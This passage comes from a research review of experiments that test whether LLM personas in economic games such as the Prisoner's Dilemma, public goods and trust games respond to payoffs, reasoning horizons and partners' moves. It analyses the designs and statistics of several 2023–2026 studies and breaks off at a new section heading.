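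Rewording the sentence that announced the chance of another round raised cooperation from 0 of 40 choices to 37 of 40. One version stated the chance that "the session continues with another round", and the other the chance that it "goes on for one more round". To find this sentence, Nakajima split two complete versions of the instructions that produced different behaviour into six blocks and swapped one block at a time, in both directions. He then confirmed the effect in 20 new episodes for each version. The words and their position changed together, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered.

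In 640 episodes of a single-round game, changing the wording altered GPT-4.1's cooperation rate by 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. The model's sensitivity to wording therefore seems specific to how the instructions present repetition.

Another set of runs supports the same conclusion. Under one presentation of the task, the bare model cooperated 10 percent of the time in a single-round game. When Nakajima used the same presentation in a repeated game, first-round cooperation was 75 percent at δ = 0.10 and 100 percent at δ = 0.90. The rise from 75 to 100 percent could be a response to δ, but he did not count it because cooperation had reached its ceiling. The two increases are odd if the model was weighing incentives. A game with δ = 0.10 lasts 1.1 rounds on average, so it hardly differs from a single-round game, yet cooperation rose by 65 points. Going from 1.1 expected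 rounds to ten added only 25 more, though the ceiling left no room for a larger increase. Much of the rise in cooperation apparently came from the announcement that the game might continue, whatever the probability attached to it.

In the label-swap experiment, Nakajima kept the payoffs of a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma but swapped the names of the two moves, so that "Cooperate" earned more points than "Defect" whatever the partner did. With the payoffs from the student experiment, "Cooperate" would earn 50 or 25 points, depending on the partner's move, and "Defect" would earn 40 or 12. A player who cares about points should choose "Cooperate", but GPT-4.1 chose "Defect" in all 40 cases.

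GPT-4.1 followed the label and earned fewer points as a result. It may have done this because so many textbooks give "defect" as the correct answer to a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, or because the word itself influences the model more generally. Separating these explanations would require using the same two labels in a game that is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, which Nakajima did not do. He also notes that numerical payoffs did affect the model's behaviour in other conditions, so the label does not always determine its choice.

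In the label-swap game, adding any of the sixteen personas switched the model's choice to "Cooperate". This doesn't show whether personas make the model attend to payoffs, because "Cooperate" was now both the agreeable-sounding word and the better-paid move. Nakajima had also registered a broader test, covering cases where the persona and some feature of the task favored opposite choices. Only 90 of 704 choices, or 13 percent, followed the task. The label-swap game accounted for this imbalance, and results in the repeated games were mixed.

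### How far the results extend

The reversal also has a more basic problem, because Nakajima did not include a control with a neutral sentence of the same length and punctuation before the task. GPT-4.1's choices were so sensitive to the form of the prompt that an irrelevant opening sentence might have had some of the same effect. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the difference between the bare model and the personas is due to what the descriptions mean.

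The intervals above apply only to these sixteen prompts in this model, because the descriptions are a fixed set rather than a random sample of personas. When Nakajima accounted for the possibility of drawing sixteen other descriptions, the intervals for the spread between personas became much wider. With wording A and δ = 0.10, for example, the interval for the standard deviation widened from 0.41–0.44 to 0.27–0.49.

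A smaller set of runs on Google's Gemini gave different results. Nine of 24 pairs of persona and condition (38 percent) had intermediate cooperation rates, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4.1 under the same rule. Several effects of wording and labelling went the opposite way. In the label-swap game, the bare Gemini model chose the better-paid move 79 percent of the time even though that move was labelled "Cooperate", while GPT-4.1 never chose it. When Nakajima changed the payoffs so that the move labelled "Defect" paid more, the bare Gemini model chose that move 97.5 percent of the time. The labels had not changed, so this shift is much closer to an incentive response than anything in the GPT-4.1 label experiment.

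The Gemini results are less reliable, because the service did not specify a fixed version of the model and the model's behaviour shifted during the study. Nakajima repeated a set of ten check questions. At first all ten of Gemini's answers matched the baseline, but later only six or seven did. GPT-4.1 matched on all ten throughout. He therefore reports the Gemini figures as a description, not a replication.

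Nakajima proposes that the next round of tests include a neutral opening sentence as a control, vary δ and wording independently, and use the same action labels in a different game. He would also name the candidate personas in advance and use simulations to work out how many episodes are needed to detect a response if one exists.

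## Experiments that change the payoffs and keep the persona

Nakajima's experiment with sixteen personas did not settle whether characters played by GPT-4.1 respond to incentives, because the estimated effect of δ was too uncertain. Other researchers have made larger or different changes. They have shown or hidden payoff tables, multiplied every payoff by the same number, and rewarded players for giving the same answer or different ones.

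The natural baseline is the same model without a persona. If an incentive doesn't change that model's choices, it may fail to change the persona's choices for the same reason, whatever the persona's description says.

### How bare models react

Early results suggested that models responded very little to incentives. Besides the 2023 GPT-3.5 experiment, Anwar and Georgalos describe a 2025 paper by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 also did not react to changes in δ. GPT-4 did react to its partner, and tended not to return to cooperation after the partner defected once. Both models are now much less capable than the best models.

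Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 or 2025. They asked each model for its move in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, 50 times per situation. The answers directly show how each model's move depends on the previous round. The prompts called the moves L and R, so the words "cooperate" and "defect" could not influence the choice.

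One set of runs changed only the stated chance of stopping, giving δ values of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Neither Claude nor Llama changed how it played. As δ fell, Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 cooperated less after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection. GPT-4o's cooperation after mutual defection rose and fell without following δ.

Llama's lack of response was not a mistake. It played grim, and with these payoffs (5 for temptation, 3 for reward, 1 for punishment, 0 for the sucker's payoff), cooperating with a grim partner does at least as well as defecting when

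δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The experiment never went below that value, so grim remained an equilibrium throughout. Claude's unchanging rule, which was to cooperate except immediately after its partner had exploited it, is harder to defend. A partner who always defects earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. Because the 5 comes first, any chance of the game stopping makes constant defection better than cooperating. At δ = 0.5, the defector expects about 7.3 points and a cooperator 6.

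Pal and colleagues also varied the payoffs. Mutual cooperation always paid 10, but defecting earned x points more than cooperating whatever the partner did, with x ranging from 0 to 10. GPT-5 cooperated less as x rose and came close to always defecting at the top of the range. Gemini and GPT-4o moved from forgiving rules to versions of grim. Claude kept its usual rule until x = 10, when it switched to tit-for-tat. That rule still opens with cooperation, even though mutual cooperation and mutual defection both pay 10 when x = 10.

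A known final round also removes the chance of future play. When Pal and colleagues announced exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last one.

Newer models vary just as much. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 bare models, including some released in 2026. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through round nine of ten and never in round ten, so it clearly took the end of the game into account. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, well above the 10 to 20 percent typical of people. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 percent of the time in every round, so it could hardly cooperate less in the last one.

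In Pal and colleagues' experiment, adding one sentence often had more effect than changing δ. The sentence "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect almost everywhere. A persona prompt also partly describes what a player wants, so it could plausibly outweigh the payoffs.

### Personas on or off, payoffs shown or hidden

Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, concluded that a persona's identity can override its incentives. They built a one-round game for four agents. An industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, a government regulates or doesn't, an activist campaigns or stays quiet, and a citizen buys green or cheap products. They wrote 53 scenarios, each with a story and a payoff table covering all 16 combinations of moves. In 41 scenarios, it is an equilibrium for all four to choose the green move. In the other 12, the equilibrium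 is a "tragedy of the commons" in which nobody does. One of these 12 describes a trade embargo that makes clean production impossible and pollution very profitable.

The agents either had a persona or did not, and either saw the payoff table or had to infer the incentives from the story. The industrialist persona, for example, runs a large manufacturer and prefers profit and flexibility but worries that scandals will bring harsh regulation. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, small open models from 2023 and 2024. Each scenario ran five times per condition.

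In the 12 tragedy scenarios, agents with personas never reached an equilibrium, except in 4 of 60 games with Qwen-7B when the payoffs were hidden. Without personas and with the payoffs shown, Qwen-32B reached an equilibrium in 90 percent of games and Qwen-7B in 65 percent. Llama and Mistral did not reach one in any condition. Manoranjan and Gaikwad take this as evidence that the personas suppressed the models' responses to payoffs.

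However, the comparison changes more than the persona. Agents without a persona were told that they were players in a strategic game and should choose based on the payoff information. According to the paper's appendix, these agents were also instructed to reason towards an equilibrium. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from removing the persona and how much came from the instructions to solve the game.

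The scenarios with a green equilibrium also suggest that the agents without personas were not following the payoffs. With the payoffs hidden, Qwen-32B without personas reached an equilibrium in 96.1 percent of these games. Showing the payoffs reduced this to 16.6 percent. Mistral fell from 98.0 to 50.2 percent and Qwen-7B from 95.6 to 52.7 percent. Agents that read the table correctly and chose their best responses should have still reached an equilibrium in most of these games.

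The strategic instructions may have made Qwen favour selfish-sounding moves, which suited one group of scenarios and not the other. The published outcome counts are too inconsistent to check this. For Qwen-32B, they include 54 equilibria in the 60 tragedy games but no game with the full tragedy outcome, although the paper classifies all 54 as tragedies.

Reaching an equilibrium is also a strict test of whether a persona responds to payoffs, because it depends on all four agents. If each agent independently made the required move 80 percent of the time, all four would do so in 41 percent of games. An activist who always campaigns can keep the group from the tragedy outcome even if the industrialist responds perfectly to the payoffs.

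The appendix allows a more direct comparison. The next table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often all four agents chose the green move when they had personas.

| Model, with personas | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden (%) | Green scenarios, payoffs shown (%) | Tragedy scenarios, payoffs hidden (%) | Tragedy scenarios, payoffs shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 99.5 | 45 | 0 |
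| Mistral-7B | 100 | 90 | 58 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81 | 75 | 32 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89 | 98 | 28 | 0 |

The tragedy columns depend on reading a yes/no label in the appendix as marking whether the agents had personas, as it does in the neighbouring tables. If that reading is right, then when the same four personas could see the payoffs, they chose the all-green outcome in at least three-quarters of games when it was an equilibrium and never when it was not, so at least some of them were not following a fixed habit.

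Part of this difference comes from the stories, which changed along with the payoffs. Even with the payoff tables hidden, the all-green outcome was much less common in the tragedy scenarios. But showing the tables eliminated the remaining all-green games without changing the stories, so the agents were responding to information about payoffs. Their response was incomplete, because every tragedy game with the payoffs shown ended with at least one agent who could have earned more by switching.

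Two of the explanations that Qwen-7B wrote while playing the industrialist fit this account. When the payoffs were hidden, it wrote that economic conditions favoured pollution but chose clean production, citing its long-term responsibilities. Given a payoff table, it compared payoffs of 15 and 14 for polluting with very low or negative ones for clean production, and chose to pollute.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad did not test larger models, so their results may be weak evidence about current ones. The title's claim that identity overrides incentives is also too strong for the four models they tested. The personas made the agents less likely to reach the predicted equilibrium, but the agents still changed their moves when the payoffs changed.

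### Multiplying every payoff

Changing the numbers in a prompt can affect a model even when the incentives stay the same. Multiplying every payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma by ten leaves the game strategically identical, because the tens cancel in the formula for the lowest δ at which cooperation is worthwhile, (50 − 40)/(50 − 25). An experimenter can therefore use multiplication as a placebo, like rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

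Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran this test on Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. These models are much newer than those in the four-agent game, though several are the smaller versions in their families. Each model played ten-round games against itself, trying to minimise its penalties. Mutual cooperation gave each player a penalty of 2, and mutual defection gave each a penalty of 6. When one player exploited the other, the exploiter received 0 and the exploited player 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran 10,000 games in five languages.

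Cooperation changed with the payoff scale in every model. Grok's rate ranged from 27 to 91 percent across the ten scales, and GPT's from 44 to 68 percent. Claude's range was the narrowest, from 37 to 45 percent. The models moved in different directions, so averaging them hid much of the effect. People also respond to the size of the stakes, but usually modestly, and mostly when the amounts are large relative to their income.

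Each agent also had a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The table shows how much more often the cooperative persona cooperated than the selfish one, in percentage points. A negative number means the selfish persona cooperated more often.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | At least one penalty above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
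| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

With the smallest payoffs, the selfish persona cooperated more in all five models. With larger payoffs, this difference reversed in Claude and Gemini, almost disappeared in GPT, and remained in Qwen and Grok. Testing Claude at only one scale could therefore suggest either that the personas worked as intended or that they had the opposite effect.

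Han and colleagues suggest four possible explanations, without claiming to know the cause: models may process fractions differently from larger numbers, the story and persona do not scale with the penalties, companies train their models differently, or models may have learned a distorted version of how people react to stakes.

Another possibility is that the models misread the penalties as rewards. The game would then still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but with the two moves reversed. A selfish player would choose the move the researchers count as cooperation, because it would earn 10 instead of 6 if the partner chose the other move, and 2 instead of 0 if the partner chose the same one. A cooperative player would prefer the other move, because each player would earn 6 if both chose it, but only 2 if both chose the first. The researchers would record the selfish player as cooperating and the cooperative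 one as defecting, as they did in the reversed cases.

There is some evidence of this kind of mistake. In an earlier study by much of the same team, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) used the same game and suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku was maximising its penalties in Vietnamese when they multiplied the payoffs by 0.1. In the newer study, the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward. Those two prompts can't explain all of Qwen's reversal, which averaged 91 points across the five languages. Even if it had been a full 100 points in both Arabic and Chinese, it would still have averaged about 85 in the other three.

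The researchers confirmed that their software assigned the penalties correctly, but they note that this doesn't show that the models understood the dilemma. A selfish persona that misread the penalties may have been responding to incentives as it understood them. A quiz on the rules for each persona at each payoff scale, like the one Duffy and colleagues gave their students, would help separate misunderstanding from indifference to incentives.

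The placebo result also makes other payoff experiments harder to interpret. For example, raising the reward for cooperation from 0.8 to 1.2 changes both the incentive and the kind of number in the prompt. An experimenter could repeat the comparison with every payoff multiplied by 100. A response that appears at both scales is much more likely to reflect the incentive.

### Rewards for matching and for differing

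A simpler kind of game offers better evidence that personas can respond to incentives. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching another player's answer, and some earned a reward for giving a different one.

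The researchers measured the agreement rate, the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If players choose evenly among 25 answers, the rate is 4 percent. The table gives average rates over twelve topics for people and for 16 bare models, each playing against copies of itself. The models, queried in November 2025, included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

| Players | Any valid answer (%) | Reward for matching (%) | Reward for differing (%) |
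|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| Bare models | 58 | 72 | 27 |

Both groups responded in the right direction. The models answered "1" about 6 percent of the time when they could name any positive number and 79 percent of the time when they were rewarded for matching. But not every model responded. Gemma 3 27B agreed with itself 92 or 93 percent of the time under all three sets of instructions.

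The researchers then repeated the experiment with fifty personas, based on the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of fifty of the human participants, and used the same personas in every condition. If every persona had followed a fixed habit, the expected agreement rate would have been the same whether the game rewarded matching or differing answers. A persona that always said "Paris" would say so in both cases, and one that chose among several cities would choose with the same probabilities. Ballestero and colleagues report that the personas made the models behave somewhat more like people but left the main results unchanged, including the response to incentives, so at least some personas must have changed how they answered.

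This comparison is cleaner than the payoff experiments because the prompts for matching and differing are almost identical except for the reward rule. It is also an easier test, because telling a model that it wins only if the answers differ is close to telling it to give an unusual answer, which doesn't conflict with being a 46-year-old supervisor. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, an agreeable persona may have to act against its description to earn more.

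When rewarded for giving different answers, the models repeated one another's answers significantly more often than people did, even with fifty different backgrounds. When the researchers paired different models, adding personas did not help them give different answers and made them worse at giving matching ones.

The models had enough possible answers to differ more often. In another test, the researchers had bare models list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random. Two copies of the same model then agreed only 12 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the same set of models when they were simply rewarded for differing. The models' written reasoning also changed more than their answers. References to obscure choices and similar strategies became 68 percentage points more common when differing was rewarded, while agreement fell by only 31 points. A persona may therefore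 explain an incentive correctly but respond to it weakly.

### When the persona matters more than the game

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) directly compares the effect of personas with the effect of changing the game. The study used the public chat versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. In its trust game, a sender with 12 points can pass 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them to a receiver. The experimenter triples the amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. The models played this once, for six rounds, or for up to six rounds with a one-in-six chance of stopping after each, which gives about four rounds on average.

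Each chatbot played without a persona, as a selfish player, and as an unselfish player. The choice of persona affected the amounts sent more than the model or the version of the game did. The personas may still have responded to the game. An instruction to be selfish directly affects how much to send, while the number of rounds matters only through what the partner might do later. A selfish persona could therefore respond correctly to a longer game and still send much less than an unselfish one.

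ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more points in the six-round game than in the single-round one, as theory predicts, but Bard did not. Ou and colleagues describe the models' reactions to changes in the game as random rather than stable, though somewhat better when ChatGPT-4 played a selfish or unselfish persona. This improvement suggests that a persona doesn't necessarily make a model less sensitive to incentives. Having a clear goal may have helped ChatGPT-4 work out what the payoffs implied.

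The design limits how much we can conclude from these results. The chatbots played up to 30 games in response to a single request, so the games were not independent. They also played without a persona before playing as the selfish and unselfish ones, with the earlier games still in the chat history. All three chatbots are now very old.

A public goods experiment by Huynh and colleagues came closer to varying the incentive alone. Three agents each decided whether to put 10 points into a common pool, which the experimenter multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided equally among them. A contributor got back 3.7, 6.7 or 9.7 of their own 10 points, plus a share of anything the others contributed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large all cooperated more as the multiplier rose, in both English and Vietnamese.

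The researchers do not report this increase separately for the cooperative and selfish personas. The selfish ones contributed only about 0 to 2 percent of the time overall, so most of the increase probably came from the cooperative ones. The selfish personas could still be responding to incentives, because they lost points by contributing at every multiplier. As with the human free riders, the experiment could have revealed a habit only if contributing returned more points than they gave up, which here requires a multiplier above 3.

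### Survival stakes and human-like variety

Downes and colleagues made the consequences of a choice carry over from one period to the next. Their Claude, Llama and Nova agents took supplies from a shared stock over eight periods. One condition only described the payoffs. In another, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 units per period, and left the game permanently if its reserve reached zero. To survive, an agent needed to average at least 13.75 units taken per period.

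Afterwards, the surviving agents stated how much they would take given each possible average taken by the others. When the others took little, Llama agents with a reserve asked for about 18 units, 12 fewer than those without one. Nova agents with a reserve asked for about 9 fewer. The reserve hardly changed Claude's answers, but during the game, Claude agents without one took almost 18 units more in the final period than in the middle, compared with 6 more for those with one.

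These are real changes in behaviour, but it is hard to say whether they were the right ones. The researchers warned the agents that the shared stock could collapse and remove everyone, which was a reason to take less. In the game they programmed, though, the stock could not collapse and one agent's withdrawals never affected another's survival, so taking more was always safer. Between 22 and 32 percent of the agents with a reserve ran out, including 13 of Claude's 60. The condition also added a running balance and new arithmetic to the prompt, so the agents may have been responding to those rather than to the threat of removal.

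The agents' responses varied far less than people's do. Without a reserve, between 92 and 100 percent of agents followed the same pattern, taking less when others took more. With a reserve, Nova's agents varied more and only about half followed this pattern, but there were still no free riders. None of the agents had a persona, however, and Downes and colleagues say they could not rule out that different characters would have produced more variety.

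They argue that language models lack this variety because they learn to predict text about other people's choices and never have anything at stake. Simpler programs that learn by trial and error from their own payoffs provide some support. According to Anwar and Georgalos, Kasberger and colleagues found in 2026 that the same economic factors govern cooperation in these programs as in people. But GPT-5 also cooperated less as the cost of cooperation rose, without learning from payoffs during the experiment, so a model can respond to the stakes in a prompt without having any of its own.

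*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) builds personas from theory and human data and tests them on new games. Building personas this way addresses a weakness of ordinary descriptions, because an age and an occupation reveal little about how someone reasons about payoffs. Testing on new games is more demanding than matching human averages in a familiar one, because fixed habits are unlikely to fit many games with different incentives.

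## Whether personas adapt to partners and experience during play

The payoff experiments compared separate runs. A persona can also change its behaviour within a single run while the payoffs stay the same, for example after a partner defects or a gamble goes wrong. Such a change rules out a fixed habit but, as with tit-for-tat, doesn't establish that the persona is responding to incentives.

### Inferring a rule from a record of moves

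Researchers work out which rule a player follows by comparing the player's moves with those each candidate rule prescribes. The table shows the next move under five rules (C for cooperate, D for defect), given what happened in the previous round.

| Rule | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only you defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
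| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | D | D | C |
| Grim | C | D | D | D |

Win-stay-lose-shift means repeating your last move if your partner cooperated and switching if your partner defected. It differs from tit-for-tat only after rounds in which you defected, so you can't tell the two apart from a record without such rounds.

If the partner never defects, every rule in the table except "always defect" produces cooperation in every round, so a constant cooperator has the same record as a conditional one, however long they play. Only rounds that follow a defection can distinguish the two. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment with GPT-5.2, these were 46.5 percent of rounds when people could not chat with the model, but only about 16 percent when they could, because chatting led to so much cooperation.

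Players also make mistakes, so Anwar and Georgalos assume that a player departs from its rule with probability γ in each round. The likelihood of a record under a given rule is then

(1 − γ)^(number of moves that fit) × γ^(number that don't).

With γ = 0.1, a record of ten moves is 729 times as likely under a rule that fits all ten as under one that fits seven. If two rules prescribe the same ten moves, the ratio is 1 and the record is no evidence for either over the other.

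The estimates also depend on how the partner behaves. Without chat, tit-for-tat accounted for an estimated 90 percent of GPT-5.2's play. When people could chat with it before each game, that share fell to 47 percent and grim rose to 43 percent. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the shift to the human players' different moves, not to a change in the model.

Another approach measures how much each move depends on the previous round, without naming a rule. Han and colleagues calculate reciprocity, or how much more often a player cooperates after the partner cooperated than after the partner defected. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who ignores the partner. It is also 0 for win-stay-lose-shift, which depends on the combination of both players' moves and needs its own measure. In the games Han and colleagues ran, the models' moves depended more on their own previous move than on the partner's.

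Pooling different personas can produce that pattern on its own. If half the personas always cooperate and half always defect, cooperation always follows cooperation and defection always follows defection, even though no persona is reacting to anything. A test for adaptation must therefore examine each persona separately.

### Scripted partners and an unscripted one

Scripting the partner's moves guarantees that some personas will face defection. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2023) used this method with GPT-3.5, and its 2024 revision covers three versions of the model. Phelps and Russell wrote three role prompts each for cooperative, altruistic, selfish and competitive characters, plus three controls. One of the selfish characters was a shrewd businessperson who exploits opportunities for profit. They also varied surface features such as capital letters and the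 names of the moves, which gave 450 simulated participants.

Each participant played six-round Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs of $7, $5, $3 and $0. One partner always cooperated, another always defected, and two played tit-for-tat, one opening with cooperation and the other with defection. The table shows whether the personas' cooperation depended on the partner.

| Personas | March 2023 version | June 2023 version | November 2023 version |
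|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altruistic | Yes | Yes | Only slightly |
| Selfish | Yes | Yes | Not detectably |
| Competitive | Not detectably | Yes | Not detectably |

In the November version, altruistic personas cooperated at least 75 percent of the time with every partner. The same descriptions produced much more conditional play in the June version, so how fixed a persona looked depended on the model as well as the prompt. Phelps and Russell had predicted nearly constant behaviour from the altruistic, selfish and competitive characters, so the November version came closest to playing them as intended.

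The cooperative personas adapted, but they weren't playing tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates once in six rounds against a partner who always defects, but three times against a tit-for-tat partner who opens with defection, because the two take turns defecting. Phelps and Russell expected the cooperative personas to distinguish between these partners but found no significant difference.

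A selfish persona can be right to ignore its partner when the partner's moves never change, because defecting then earns more in every round. Against a tit-for-tat partner who opens with cooperation, however, defecting throughout earns $22, while cooperating for five rounds and defecting in the last earns $32. A selfish persona that plays the same way against both partners therefore earns less than it could against at least one of them.

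*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (July 2026) tested twenty more detailed personas on newer but small open models: phi4, Ministral 3, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. In each of 15 rounds, the persona and its partner exchanged messages in Portuguese and then chose to split or steal. Each got 3 points if both split and 1 point if both stole. If only one stole, that player got 5 points and the other got none. The partner was GPT-4.1 mini, which was told to converse naturally but was given no strategy.

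Both players split in about 74 percent of rounds. With phi4 and Ministral, the personas split in every round of most sessions. With the two Gemma models, the same personas changed their moves more often. For instance, Gemma 3's sessions included the strategies win-stay-lose-shift and grim at the lower of two temperature settings, and were mostly tit-for-tat and constant splitting at the higher one.

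Cooperation also varied with the character descriptions. Trusting, generous and dutiful personas cooperated most consistently, while self-interested ones had more rounds of mutual stealing. The "analytical" personas, one emotionally detached and the other fond of risk, were the group that most often stole from a partner who chose to split. That group has only two members, so the result may not extend to other analytical characters.

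The sessions labelled "always split" are hard to interpret because the procedure applies that label whenever the persona split 15 times, regardless of what the partner did. One persona, Hugo, is described as retaliating if betrayed, but if his partner never stole, he would receive the same label as Miguel, an idealist who refuses to exploit anyone. The procedure can also label a persona "grim" on very little evidence, such as a single steal by the partner in round 14 and a steal in reply in round 15.

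The study also can't show who was adapting to whom. The persona groups that exploited GPT-4.1 mini most were also slightly more likely to be its victims, and either side could have been reacting to the other. Affonso's benchmark avoids this problem in some conditions by using thirteen scripted opponents, including tit-for-tat and a player that punishes with increasingly long runs of defection. *Split or Steal* similarly recommends that future work give the partner a few fixed policies and keep its conversational style constant.

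### A fixed level of reasoning

A model could also reason the same way throughout a game, whatever happens in it. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, concluded that this is true of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, after testing sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo used no persona prompts, only neutral, cooperative and competitive descriptions of the game, so the results show roughly how the models behave by default.

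Level-k theory sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take about others. In Teo's first game, the beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A level-0 player doesn't reason strategically and picks 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes the others are level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. In the same way, a level-2 player picks 22.2 and a level-3 player picks 14.8, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. In the human experiment Teo used for comparison, the average guess was 36.7.

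Larger models mostly guessed lower, as if they took more steps, but the largest was an exception and answered 44.44 at every temperature. This is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so it may have taken two steps from the top of the range instead of the middle.

The second game was a ten-round version of the public goods game, with four players and 20 tokens each per round. People in the comparison data reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens per round, while the agents' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. Teo calls the agents static because they seemed to keep the same level of reasoning for the whole game and did not revise their beliefs.

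Rising contributions are weak evidence that personas don't adapt, because agents who update every round can produce them too. Suppose four identical agents each give 6 tokens plus half of what the others gave on average in the previous round. If they all start at 10, their contributions rise to 11, then 11.5, and approach 12. When Teo told the largest model the others' average contribution, it did give more if that average was higher. Groups made up of copies of one model may simply have no member who starts a decline. A better test would be to give a persona scripted partners whose contributions fall.

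Changing the game's horizon gave stronger evidence. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the instructions stated a chance of continuing than when they stated a fixed number of rounds. Smaller models' contributions showed no such difference. But when the instructions explicitly identified the last round, the largest model still contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature, although a self-interested player would have contributed nothing.

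Teo concludes that the model associates a level of cooperation with a type of game, such as "indefinite" or "finite", and does not work out what to do in each round. This can't be true of all models, because Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round in Affonso's tests. Teo suggests that reasoning backward from the end may require more capable models than the ones in Teo's study.

### Learning where the danger is

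In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (November 2026), Okada, Garg and colleagues had personas play a game in which they had to learn the risk of attack from experience. The agents, running on Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, chose among nine locations on a path towards a predator. Location 1 was worth 1 point, location 2 was worth 4, and so on up to 81 points at location 9. An attack took away 10 points, and attacks became more likely farther along the path. The agents started without knowing the probabilities and played 120 rounds, 60 with each of two predators, one more dangerous than the other. Every prompt included a table of all earlier choices and results.

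The researchers then estimated each agent's risk parameter, θ. If V is the agent's current estimate of the chance of escaping attack at a location worth r points, they calculate the location's value as

V × r^θ − (1 − V) × 10^θ.

The agent maximises its expected points when θ = 1 and is more cautious when θ is lower. At location 9, for example, the possible gain counts 8.1^θ times as much as the possible loss, which is about 2 times at θ = 0.33 and almost 19 times at θ = 1.40.

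| Player | θ | Average location | Points per round | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Averse" persona | 0.33 | 3.1 | 7.7 | 15 |
| "Neutral" persona | 0.70 | 4.5 | 12.1 | 27 |
| "Risky" persona | 1.40 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 58 |
| People | 0.739 | 4.9 | 11.4 | 33 |

The personas' θ values come from a preliminary test with 50 agents per persona, and the other columns come from the second half of the solo rounds in the main experiment. The three personas fall on either side of the human average, but the label "averse" is misleading. That prompt tells the agent that the best choice has the highest average payoff and that it should weigh gains and losses evenly. An agent that followed this instruction would have a θ near 1. The persona clearly affected the agents' behaviour, but not as instructed, since they were the most cautious of the three and earned about half as much as the risky ones.

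Whether a persona shaped only an agent's early choices or all of them depended on how cautious the persona was. In the preliminary test, six of the eight personas went farther along the path when facing the less dangerous predator. The instructions identified the predators only by colour, so these agents must have learned the difference from experience, although their personas still influenced how far they went overall.

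The other two personas told the agent to prefer safe options. All 100 of these agents stayed at location 1 in every round, so they never got results from the more rewarding locations, which might have changed their behaviour. A persona can produce a fixed habit by keeping the agent from gathering relevant experience, even if the model is able to learn from it. To test whether these agents only lacked experience or would have ignored it, researchers could make them visit other locations for the first twenty rounds and then let them choose.

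The researchers fitted a single θ to all of an agent's rounds, so the estimated parameters can't show whether its attitude to risk changed over time. Their estimates of learning are also less reliable for extreme personas. The boldest persona appeared to learn very little from attacks, but it nearly always went to the far end, so its choices provide little evidence of what it learned.

In a second phase, each agent played 60 rounds with a partner, and both ended up at the midpoint of their two choices. On average, the partners moved towards each other, as people do. But cautious agents moved more than bold ones (0.67 locations against 0.36), whereas among people the bold partner moved more (0.54 against 0.34).

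People and agents differed more in the round-by-round data. For each location that separated them from their partner, people closed the gap by 0.37 locations in the next round, while the agents closed it by 0.08. People also adjusted to their partner's latest move, but the agents did not detectably do so. Some of the agents' movement may have had little to do with their partner's wishes, because a bold partner pulls a cautious agent to locations it would not have tried alone, where it can discover that the rewards are worth the risk.

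### Swapping personas and memories

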